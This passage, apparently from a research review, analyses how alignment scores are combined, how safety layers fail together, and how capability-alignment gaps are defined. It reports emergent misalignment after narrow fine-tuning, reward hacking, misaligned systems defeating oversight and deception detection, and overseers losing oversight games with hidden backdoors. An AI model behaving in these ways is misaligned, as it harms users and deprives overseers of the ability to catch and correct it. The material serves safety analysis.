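The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. It is appropriate if the components are substitutes, meaning that an extra 0.1 of interpretability reduces danger by the same amount as an extra 0.1 of robustness, whatever the current scores are.

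The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root, so a single score of zero makes the combined score zero. It suits cases where every component has to work. If the scores are independent probabilities of success, their product is the probability that all the components succeed, and the geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as that product.

Taking the minimum makes the combined score equal to the lowest individual score. The theory is that alignment is only as strong as its weakest part, because an attacker, or a misaligned system looking for a way around its safeguards, can exploit a single weakness however strong the other parts are.

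A modeller who multiplies failure probabilities treats the components as backups for one another, so catastrophe occurs only if all of them fail. Each failure probability is 1 minus the component's score. Safety engineers call this approach defence in depth.

Two hypothetical developers are each scored on four components. One has similar scores on all four, while the other scores very high on two and very low on one.

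| Rule | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | Safer profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | tie |
| Geometric mean | 0.6 | 0.45 | even |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.1 | even |
| Product of failure probabilities | 2.6% | 0.45% | uneven |

In the last row a lower number is better. The even profile fails with probability $0.4^4 = 0.0256$ and the uneven one with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.0045$, because two strong layers stop nearly everything before the weak ones matter. The same four numbers therefore make the uneven developer anything from six times worse to almost six times better than its rival. (The product rule also needs the scores to be real probabilities. A benchmark score of 0.6 doesn't mean that a safeguard works 60 percent of the time.)

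Gan's stock of safety knowledge, S, fits the backup theory, because each addition to it works like an independent extra layer. Taking minus the natural logarithm of the failure probabilities gives an S of 3.7 for the even profile and 5.4 for the uneven one. A modeller who builds S by adding up the contributions of separate methods is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the methods act as independent backups.

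### Chains and backups

There are good arguments that at least some parts of alignment form a chain, in which each part has to succeed. Großmann argues that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Developers may define a target well but be unable to train a system to meet it, or to verify that the system does. Individually aligned systems can also behave badly as a group.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give a small example of how little partial success can help. An AI agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. The humans want both trains to go straight and would accept one of them turning, but if both turn, they crash. The agent assigns exactly the same values as the humans to three of the settings but mistakenly gives the crash the highest value. Its average agreement with the humans is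 75 percent, yet it will crash the trains if it has enough power to get what it values.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version for any world with finitely many states, none of which humans consider perfect. An agent can pass a test that allows disagreement about even one state and still steer towards the worst state. But the theorem shows only that such agents exist, not how likely training is to produce one. It also describes behaviour as the agent's optimising power grows without limit. The theorem is a reason to distrust averages when scoring how well a powerful system's goals match its developers', but it is much weaker evidence about present systems.

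Other components look more like backups. Oversight and deception detection exist to catch systems whose training went wrong. A realistic structure probably mixes the two theories, and then it matters which component has which score. Suppose a system turns out aligned only if specification and training both succeed, and a misaligned system does harm only if oversight and deception detection both miss it. Here are two ways to distribute the uneven profile:

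| | Specification | Training | Oversight | Deception detection | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good training, poor checks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8.6% |
| Poor training, good checks | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95% |

In the top row, for example, the chance of misalignment is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$ and the chance that both checks miss it is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. All four simple rules give both rows the same score, although one is nine times as dangerous as the other. A probability tree would preserve the difference because it keeps the order of the steps.

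The bottom row looks too optimistic, though. It assumes that the checks work as well on a badly misaligned system as on any other, but such a system may be trying to defeat them.

### Independent and shared failures

Take three layers of protection that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a common cause that disables all three. The common cause strikes 1 percent of the time, and each layer also fails for reasons of its own about 9 percent of the time, so the probability that all three fail is roughly

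$$0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.011$$

That is 1.1 percent, about eleven times the figure if the layers failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding seven more layers with the same weakness would lower it only to 1.0 percent.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the layers are independent, but 10 percent if they always fail together. Multiplying the failure probabilities without knowing whether the layers fail independently could therefore understate the risk by a factor of a billion.

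Dung and Mai then ask how far real alignment techniques share their weaknesses. They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- developers won't or can't pay the cost of safety;
- capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly;
- models start to deceive their trainers early in training;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- narrow training produces broad misbehaviour;
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
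- models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways.

The techniques that fit most easily into current practice share the most weaknesses. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. Another replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. In a third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and that the other two techniques are vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. A company using all three could count them as three layers of defence, but any one of those five conditions might defeat them all.

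Other combinations look better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty and adjust it. In Dung and Mai's table, these two techniques share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, which affects six of the seven techniques they study. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models, which gives companies a reason not to build it.

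This analysis is a set of judgments by two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call it exploratory. Their table and text disagree in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai mark a technique as vulnerable to a condition whenever it has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so the table can't be converted into a common-cause share like the tenth in the example above. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail under different conditions. Their work still makes it a poor default to assume that failures are independent across the training methods companies rely on most.

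### Weights as trade-offs

For decades, governments and international bodies have combined measures of different things into single scores, for example to rank countries on competitiveness or sustainability. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A central worry in this literature is compensability, meaning that strength in one component can make up for weakness in another.

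With a weighted arithmetic mean, the weights fix the terms of that compensation. If the score is

$$A = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n$$

then one unit of component $j$ offsets $w_j / w_r$ units of component $r$. Suppose a modeller gives oversight a weight of 0.4 and deception detection a weight of 0.1, thinking of oversight as four times as important. The formula then lets a gain of 0.1 in oversight cancel a loss of 0.4 in deception detection, which the modeller may never have intended. Giuseppe Munda, an economist who studies decisions with several criteria, has pressed this point. People choose weights as statements of importance, but a weighted sum can use them only as rates of exchange. These rates also depend on the units. If someone rescales deception detection to run from 0 to 10 and keeps the old weights, the exchange rate changes tenfold.

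A gap variable therefore contains two sets of exchange rates, one between alignment and capability and another hidden inside the alignment score.

With the geometric mean, the rate at which one component can compensate for another depends on the developer's current scores. If the weights are equal, raising one score from 0.1 to 0.11 improves the combined score as much as raising another from 0.9 to 0.99, because both are gains of 10 percent. The minimum allows no compensation, so the combined score rises only when the worst component improves. That seems too harsh if the components can partly back each other up.

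Some composite measures have weights that their makers don't have to choose. National income, for example, is calculated by using market prices to add together goods and services as different as steel and haircuts. The economist Martin Ravallion coined the term "mashup indices" for composites without such guidance, whose makers are largely free to choose the components and weights. An alignment score would be a mashup index unless someone could estimate how much each component reduces hazard.

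Errors in the exchange rates can be serious even if a score includes everything that matters. Cross and colleagues prove a version of this for an AI's goals. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about the same two things as its owners: the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it trades them off at a different rate from its owners, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

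### An AI safety index under different rules

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes a prominent composite of this kind, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index measures more than alignment, because it covers company practices such as whistleblowing policies and transparency. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators with "discretionary weights". The institute averaged their assessments into an overall score on the American grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0 and an F is anything below 0.7.

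The table applies the other rules to the published letter grades. It converts each letter grade to the lowest score that earns it, so the geometric means are slightly too low.

| Company | Published score | Geometric mean | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | F |

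The order of the top three is fairly robust. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, so OpenAI would rank above Anthropic only if nearly all the weight went to risk assessment, where OpenAI narrowly leads. But if each company is scored by its lowest grade, Anthropic's lead disappears, and fourth-placed Meta falls level with Mistral, which came last. Each company's lowest grades include the one for existential safety, the domain most relevant to a catastrophe model.

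The zeros show a practical problem with the geometric mean. It is most sensitive to scores at the bottom of the scale, where graders are least likely to distinguish one failure from another. Meta's geometric mean is about 1.08 if its F in existential safety is scored as 0.6, but about 0.55 if the F is scored as 0.01.

The lower rankings depend on small choices. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, although Alibaba Cloud got the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in the sixth. Z.ai is ahead because of score differences within the letter grades. A modeller interested only in catastrophe might reasonably drop the domain on current harms, which covers topics such as user privacy and watermarks. xAI would then rise from seventh to fifth when scored by letter grades, though rounding could erase the margins.

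Averaging can also hide change. Anthropic scored 2.67 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and almost the same in 2026. Yet its grades rose in four domains and fell in two, with risk assessment dropping from a B to a C+. (The editions don't match exactly, because the institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain.) If the six domains count equally, Anthropic could fall from a D+ to zero in existential safety and keep its overall C+.

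### Evidence for a common factor

If the components rise and fall together, their weights matter much less, because almost any weighted average ranks systems in the same order. This is the best argument for using a single alignment score, and some experiments support it.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. Since the first results in 2025, other groups have produced it in many models, for example by training them on incorrect advice or rewarding them for cheating on harmless tasks.

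One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a general "bad character" already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by isolating a small set of directions in a model's internal activity. Normal fine-tuning made 27.7 percent of the model's answers broadly misaligned. When the researchers removed those directions throughout fine-tuning, none were. Adding them to a model without this fine-tuning made it misbehave.

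Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets to measure how far the damage spreads. They recorded changes in eight behaviours, including deception, flattery, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. They excluded test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning and checked for loss of capability. A single component accounted for 77.5 percent of the variation in these changes, and all eight behaviours contributed to it in the same direction.

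They also calculated an effective number of dimensions. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation that component $i$ explains, this number is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The measure equals 1 if all eight behaviours rise and fall together perfectly, and 8 if they vary independently and equally. The result was 1.63, so a single number captures most of the variation in how badly fine-tuned models have gone wrong.

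### Evidence against it

The common component misses information that is important for catastrophe models. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, deception and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons were the two behaviours that followed it least closely. The researchers also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the eight-question test that many studies use. In 68 percent of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The largest differences were most often in deception.

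The effect is also less universal than early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training earlier usually prevented it while preserving over 90 percent of performance on the intended task. That study found a strong relationship between the effect and model size, whereas Domingues and colleagues found no clear one. Different training procedures and tests may explain the disagreement. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that even broad misbehaviour varies in severity from question to question.

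Damage to one part of alignment may spread to other parts more than repair does. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. They then used two methods to adjust its internal activity towards honesty. The honesty score rose to between 75 and 79 percent, well above its original level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only by about half, to between 21 and 24 percent.

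Comparisons between released models show a weaker common factor than the fine-tuning experiments do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47 percent of the variation. Three factors explained 77 percent, and the paper labels them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated, at 0.01.

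Models that do well on some of the benchmarks tend to do worse on others. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did worse on a test of unnecessary refusals. Since several of the eight benchmarks reward refusal, a simple average counts refusal several times, and a developer can raise the average by making a model refuse indiscriminately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

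Tests within one component of alignment may still share a common factor. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that a single dimension largely accounts for whether models refuse requests across different types of harm. A modeller could therefore combine refusal tests into one score and lose fairly little information, but that would not be a good reason to merge refusal with honesty.

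Agents show a similar split. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan tested leading models for reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, in 0.8 percent of cases, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. But Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Which company's models look best therefore depends on whether the modeller gives more weight to training the right goals or to robustness. Oversight can also change separately. OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability fell with GPT-6 Astra, which means a monitor reading the model's written reasoning was less able to catch misbehaviour.

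These findings are compatible because the two kinds of study measure different things. Fine-tuning experiments make one change to a finished model and record which behaviours get worse. Comparisons between released models reflect years of choices about what to improve. A common cause can damage many behaviours at once even if developers have to improve them one at a time. A risk model should account for both, since it has to forecast how alignment progress accumulates and how protections fail.

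The evidence for a common factor therefore supports using an average score to detect that a model has gone badly wrong, but it undermines scores that multiply the failure probabilities of separate safeguards. If one internal change can make a model deceptive, abusive and hostile to oversight at once, safeguards that depend on its good behaviour are likely to fail together, and multiplying their failure probabilities will make the system look much safer than it is. None of these studies scored interpretability or human oversight alongside the models' behaviour, so a modeller can't use them to estimate how often those outside checks would fail at the same time.

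## Differences, ratios and time lags: how the gap is defined

A modeller with one number for capability, C, and one for alignment, A, can define the gap between them in four common ways. The same world can be getting worse under one definition and better under another.

| Definition | Formula | Unit | What the modeller has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | $C - A$ | points on a shared scale | one point of alignment offsets one point of capability |
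| Weighted log gap | $\ln C - k \ln A$ | none | both scales have a true zero, and $k$ is known |
| Time lag | time until A reaches the level that today's C requires | years | how much alignment each level of capability requires, and how fast alignment will grow |
| Race between two dates | chance that alignment arrives second | probability | each side has a finish line |

### Differences

Sienicki and Sienicki use the simplest definition. Their gap at time $t$ is

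$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where the second term is society's capacity to control AI. They describe what it would take to build the common scale that the two terms still lack. A modeller would have to express capability as the demands it places on particular safeguards, then measure control capacity against those same demands. Squeezing two unrelated indices into a range from 0 to 1 wouldn't make them comparable. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the choice of scales and weights affects both the size of the gap and how fast it seems to change.

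Defining the gap as a ratio instead of a difference can reverse its trend. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alignment score out of 100 rose from 60 to 75 between the two models. Capability minus alignment would grow from 90 to 99, while capability divided by alignment would fall from 2.5 to about 2.3.

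| Capability scale | Gap at GPT-5 | Gap at Fable 5.2 | Apparent situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI as published | 90 | 99 | capability ahead, gap widening |
| ECI with a unit twice as large | 90 | 87 | capability ahead, gap narrowing |
| ECI with 100 subtracted | −10 | −1 | alignment ahead, lead shrinking |

The second row shows the result if Epoch had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 140 instead of 130 when fixing its scale. Every distance on the index would halve, and Fable 5.2 would score 162. The zero point determines which side is ahead, and the unit determines whether the gap widens. In this example, the gap widens if the capability scale is multiplied by more than 0.625 and narrows if it is multiplied by less. Epoch chose both the zero and the unit arbitrarily, so none of the gaps in the three rows is a fact about AI.

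Psychologists have argued for decades about subtracting one test score from another, which they often do. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, set out the basic requirement, a common metric. The investigator must be able to say which score on one measure is comparable to a given score on the other, and vice versa. They give standard scores and age equivalents as examples of scales that might work.

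A standard score is the number of standard deviations by which a result lies above the average for a group. Standard scores would be easy to calculate for AI models, but the average gap across the group would always be zero. They could therefore show which developer is further behind than its rivals, but not whether the whole field is behind. Age equivalents, as in "reads like a twelve-year-old", are closer to the lags in years discussed below.

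Capability and safety measurements also support different kinds of claims. Once a system has shown that it can do something, that result stands. Navaie argues that a safety claim should count as a conjecture that has survived severe tests so far, not as a summary of past successes. A single new attack can refute it. The measured gap between capability and safety could therefore jump without any change to any system, if someone found a failure that had been there all along.

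Even a well-measured difference needs a boundary between adequate and inadequate control. Sienicki and Sienicki write it as $G_{\text{crit}}$ but don't give it a value. Within their model, control remains adequate if the gap starts below the boundary and never grows, and the boundary doesn't move. But the boundary may well move, for example when a company connects the same AI model to more critical infrastructure.

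### Ratios and weighted logs

Dividing capability by alignment removes part of the problem with units. If a modeller measures capability in minutes instead of hours, the ratio becomes 60 times as large at every date, but its growth rate doesn't change. The trend therefore doesn't depend on the choice of units, which is an advantage over the difference.

In exchange, both scales need a true zero, which METR's time horizon has and the ECI lacks.

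Taking logarithms turns the ratio back into a difference, and a weight then lets the two sides count unequally:

$$g = \ln C - k \ln A$$

With weight $k$, a small percentage gain in alignment offsets a percentage gain in capability $k$ times as large. Suppose capability doubles every four months, as METR's horizon has recently done, while some measure of alignment doubles once a year. The gap then widens by two doublings a year if $k = 1$, holds steady if $k = 3$, and narrows by one doubling a year if $k = 4$.

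The ECI's unit is a convention, but the weight $k$ is an empirical claim about how much protection alignment progress provides. Estimating $k$ would require the safety yield, which, as Gan notes, nobody has measured. An unweighted ratio still makes a claim of this kind, because it sets $k$ to 1.

The logarithm is also an assumption. In Gan's model the hazard is proportional to $e^{-S}$, so raising safety knowledge $S$ from 1 to 2 cuts the hazard by 63 percent, as does raising it from 4 to 5. If a modeller puts $\ln S$ into a log gap with $k = 1$ and treats that gap as the log of the hazard, the first step halves the hazard and the second cuts it by only a fifth. The log version therefore assumes diminishing returns to safety knowledge, which a reader can't tell from the word "gap" alone.

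### Lags in years

A lag looks easier to interpret, since everyone knows what a year is. It needs two ingredients that the difference and the ratio don't. One is a requirement curve, $A^*(C)$, which gives the alignment that would be sufficient for a system of capability C. The other is a forecast of alignment progress. The lag L is the time it will take for alignment to reach what today's systems already require:

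$$A(t + L) = A^*(C(t))$$

If today's systems require an alignment level of 80, and the field has reached 60 and gains 5 points a year, the lag is four years. If automated research were expected to double the pace, the lag would drop to two years, even though today's systems and methods would be the same. The lag would also be two years if the pace stayed at 5 points a year but the true requirement were 70.

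"Years behind" can also mean how long ago systems were weak enough for today's methods to be sufficient. If the requirement has been rising by 20 points a year, it stood at 60 a year ago, so alignment is one year behind. One year and four years are both correct for the same situation, and people who quote a lag rarely specify which they mean.

The backward-looking lag has the advantage of needing no forecast. Researchers could in principle test it by checking whether current methods make a model of a given age safe enough. But it can be misleading if development stops. Suppose developers freeze capability for a year and alignment rises to 65, the level that systems required nine months before the freeze. The backward-looking lag grows from 12 months to 21, while the forward-looking lag falls from four years to three. The shortfall shrinks from 20 points to 15, so only the forward-looking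 lag moves in the right direction.

Both versions depend on the requirement curve, which nobody has. The curve may not be smooth. If systems become able to deceive their evaluators at some level of capability, the requirement could rise sharply there, and the lag would grow by years within one model generation.

Sienicki and Sienicki define a different kind of lag, which compares two durations instead of two levels. The durations are the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems and the time needed to assess a change and respond adequately. If a company changes its systems every three months and needs five months to adapt its safeguards, it will keep falling behind. This lag is easier to measure than a requirement curve, since a company's own records would contain both durations. It is also weaker evidence of danger, because existing restrictions may already cover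 the change and the company can postpone deployment until the response is ready.

### The Longterm Wiki's three-year lead

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI and the long-term future, puts capabilities about three years ahead of alignment. Yet its *Safety-Capability Gap* gives the "alignment research lag" as 6 to 18 months in 2025, and for 2030 as 3 months in the optimistic case and 36 in the pessimistic one. *Safety-Capability Gap* doesn't state how much alignment the systems of 2025 required, how fast alignment was growing, or whether the lag is measured forward or back in time.

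None of these figures is evidence about the real gap. Language models generate the wiki's text, so its uncited percentages may be a model's guesses. The project is also unfinished, and the page on the gap still carries an automated note that it has "no actual content", even though a long article follows the note.

But the discrepancy would matter to anyone who used the numbers. The page gives a baseline probability of 8 to 15 percent that developers will deploy transformative AI before robust alignment exists, and raises it to 25 to 45 percent for a race in which safety lags by two years or more. A lag of 6 to 18 months is below that threshold and a lag of three years is above it, so choosing between the wiki's own estimates could roughly triple the probability.

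The page also gives ratios of research spending, which are easy to calculate because both sides are measured in dollars. It puts the overall ratio at 100 to 1 in favour of capability, but it also puts safety at about 6 percent of research budgets, which would make the ratio roughly 16 to 1. The two figures may cover different groups of organisations. In any case, dollars measure effort, so they don't provide a common unit for what the research achieves.

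### Two uncertain arrival dates

The fourth definition compares two dates instead of tracking continuous progress. The capability date is when someone builds a system able to cause a catastrophe, and the alignment date is when researchers know how to align that system. The forecaster gives a probability distribution for each date, and the risk is the probability that the alignment date comes later.

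Suppose a forecaster expects the dangerous system in 5 years, with a standard deviation of 3, and adequate alignment in 8 years, with a standard deviation of 4. If both dates follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{alignment first}) = \Phi\left(\frac{5 - 8}{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 - 2\rho \cdot 3 \cdot 4}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the dates are independent, the square root is 5 and the answer is $\Phi(-0.6)$, or about 27 percent. Alignment has a fair chance of winning despite being three years behind on average.

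The assumption that the two dates are independent is hard to defend, however, because cheaper computing and automated research would probably bring both forward, and a recession might push both back. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance that alignment comes first falls to about 11 percent. Alignment comes first mainly when it arrives unusually early or capability arrives unusually late, and a strong positive correlation makes it rare for one date to shift that far without the other shifting in the same direction.

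| Correlation | Chance that alignment comes first | Average years without adequate alignment |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 4.2 |
| 0 | 27% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 3.1 |

The last column gives the average wait over all outcomes, counting it as zero when alignment comes first. As correlation rises, this average improves while the other column gets worse. Alignment comes second more often, but by less time on average, because very long waits become rare. Whether higher correlation raises or lowers risk therefore depends on whether the danger comes when the system first appears (step hazard) or builds up over time (state hazard). A model that reports only which came first can't represent this distinction.

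Ignorance also has an odd effect here. If the forecaster becomes less sure and doubles both standard deviations, alignment's chance of winning rises from 27 to 38 percent in the independent case, because wide uncertainty pushes any race towards even odds. Nothing has become safer. (The normal distribution has a smaller fault too. It puts about 5 percent of the probability for the capability date in the past, so a distribution that starts at today's date would be better.)

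Comparing the date when alignment methods are ready with the date when the first dangerous system arrives may be the wrong way to model the gap. Capability will keep advancing after that system, so methods that are ready in time for it may fail on its successors. The two dates may also influence each other in ways that a fixed correlation doesn't capture, since some alignment research may be possible only on very advanced systems.

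### Noise in a difference

All the calculations so far treat the measurements as exact. Real scores contain random error, and subtraction makes it worse.

Psychologists use the term reliability for the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences and not noise. In their paper, Cronbach and Furby give the reliability of a difference between two scores. If capability and alignment scores vary equally across models and have independent errors, the formula reduces to

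$$r_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_C + r_A) - r_{CA}}{1 - r_{CA}}$$

Here $r_C$ and $r_A$ are the reliabilities of the two scores and $r_{CA}$ is the correlation between them. Most testers would be happy with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. But if the correlation is 0.7, the gap has a reliability of $(0.85 - 0.7)/0.3 = 0.5$, which means half of its variance is noise.

Reliability falls because subtraction removes the variation the two scores share, most of which is real, and keeps the errors of both. The more strongly the scores correlate, the less real variation remains. The gap's reliability would be 0.85 if the scores were uncorrelated, but only 0.25 at a correlation of 0.8, like the one Ren and colleagues found for TruthfulQA.

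Cronbach and Furby also point out that a simple difference is systematically related to the errors in its parts. A developer whose model scores badly on the alignment test by chance gets a wide gap. A regulator who selected the developers with the widest gaps would therefore tend to pick unlucky ones, and some of them would appear to improve at the next test without doing anything.

Measuring alignment and capability together can reduce the error in the gap a little. If an evaluator's clumsy prompting lowers both scores, part of the error cancels in the subtraction. Cronbach and Furby distinguish such linked measurements from independent ones, and expect the difference between linked measurements to be more reliable in most cases.

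A quarter of a century later, Zimmerman and Williams argue in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that this pessimism rests on misleading assumptions about the values used in such formulas, and that simple differences can be more useful than is commonly believed. One such assumption is probably that both scores vary equally. If capability scores vary three times as much as alignment scores, the example above gives a reliability of 0.81 instead of 0.5. But the gap would then correlate at about 0.96 with capability alone. It would be reliable because it was almost a copy of the capability score, and alignment would make little difference to it.

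Using ratios instead of differences doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Problems with individual difference measures based on some componential cognitive paradigms* (1989) examined scores derived from several well-known tests of thinking and concluded that ratios can have the same low reliability as differences.

How much this matters depends on the comparison, because reliability describes how well a score separates the members of a particular group. A noisy gap may be useless for ranking five similar models released in the same month but still show a large change over five years, if the tests have stayed comparable.

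### The assumption of equal and opposite effects

A difference also imposes a shape on the relationship between its parts and whatever it predicts. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, shows how to test that shape. Suppose Z is an outcome, such as the rate of serious incidents. A researcher can predict it from both scores separately:

$$Z = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 A$$

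Using $C - A$ as the only predictor is the special case in which $b_2 = -b_1$, meaning that the effects are equal in size and opposite in direction. The researcher fits the free equation and checks whether the data are compatible with that restriction. If they aren't, the difference was the wrong summary. Edwards sees no reason ever to go back to the difference, even when the data are compatible, because the researcher already has the answer from the free equation. He also rejects the defence that a difference captures something beyond its components, since anyone with both components can calculate it.

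Adding the terms $C^2$, $A^2$ and $CA$ to the equation turns it into a polynomial regression. An extra unit of capability can then do more harm where alignment is poor, which a plain difference rules out.

The restriction has failed badly in Edwards's own field. Researchers there had long predicted job satisfaction from the difference between the job people want and the job they have. When Edwards dropped the restrictions, the scores explained nearly three times as much of the variation in satisfaction, on average. He and a colleague, Harrison, also reanalysed a classic study of strain at work. The explained variation more than doubled, and they had to modify or abandon many of the original conclusions. A freer equation always fits at least as well as a restricted one, so Edwards requires a statistical test and doesn't rely on the improvement alone. These results show that a difference can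 seem natural to a whole field for years and still discard most of the usable information, but they concern people's jobs and don't show that a capability-alignment gap fails.

There have been no AI catastrophes to put in place of Z, so the method has no outcome to predict. There are also so few frontier models that an equation with five coefficients would be hard to estimate. But smaller outcomes are available, such as whether a weaker AI system succeeds in overseeing a stronger one.

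### A gap measured in Elo points

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how that success depends on the distance between the two systems. They had language models compete in four games, each between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat oversight, with every model playing both roles. They then gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role, based on the results.

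They used the Elo system from chess, in which ratings come entirely from wins and losses. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the overseen system has rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer has a 50 percent chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9 percent chance when it is 400 points behind. This solves the common-scale problem in a narrow setting. The two sides share a unit because they compete directly, and a given difference in points always corresponds to the same odds.

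Engels and colleagues then related each game rating to general capability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. In their theory, a game rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has nothing left to learn.

Finally, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points of general capability above the first trusted overseer. The overseer can first check a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the strongest system. Every check has to succeed, so the success probabilities multiply. The estimates use the number of checks that gives the highest overall chance of success.

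| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | check programs for hidden functions | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep a simulated AI under control | 9.4% |

Across the games, the same gap gives success rates that differ by a factor of more than five. Part of this difference comes from the rules, because a judge in Debate who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins. Debate's success rate is the highest in the table, but it is barely above chance. The estimated rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

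The fitted lines also give a measured exchange rate between the two systems' general capability, which most gap variables lack. Let $m_G$ be the number of game points an overseer gains per point of general capability, and $m_H$ the same for the overseen system. If the overseen system gains 100 points of general capability, a single overseer must gain about $100\,m_H/m_G$ points to keep the odds unchanged. In Debate and Wargames, the overseen side barely improved with general capability, so the overseer would need to gain very little. In Backdoor Code, the overseen side improved steeply and the overseer's line was nearly flat, so the overseer would need to gain far more than 100 points.

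This is Edwards's restriction in another form. The log-odds of successful oversight depend on $m_G$ times the overseer's capability minus $m_H$ times the other system's. The difference in capability is enough only if the slopes $m_G$ and $m_H$ are equal, which they weren't in these games. When one overseer faces one system directly, a 400-point gap is easier to manage between two strong models than between two weak ones in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but harder in Backdoor Code.

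Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from real oversight. They told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, the games are simple, and the calculation assumes that success at one link is independent of success at the next. Chatbot Arena votes also partly reflect what people like to read. The 400 points are a difference in capability between two AI systems, and alignment is included only as an assumption that the first overseer can be trusted. The result therefore estimates how far oversight can extend from a trustworthy system to more capable ones, but does not address how developers would get the first trustworthy system.

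## How models turn capability and alignment into a probability of catastrophe

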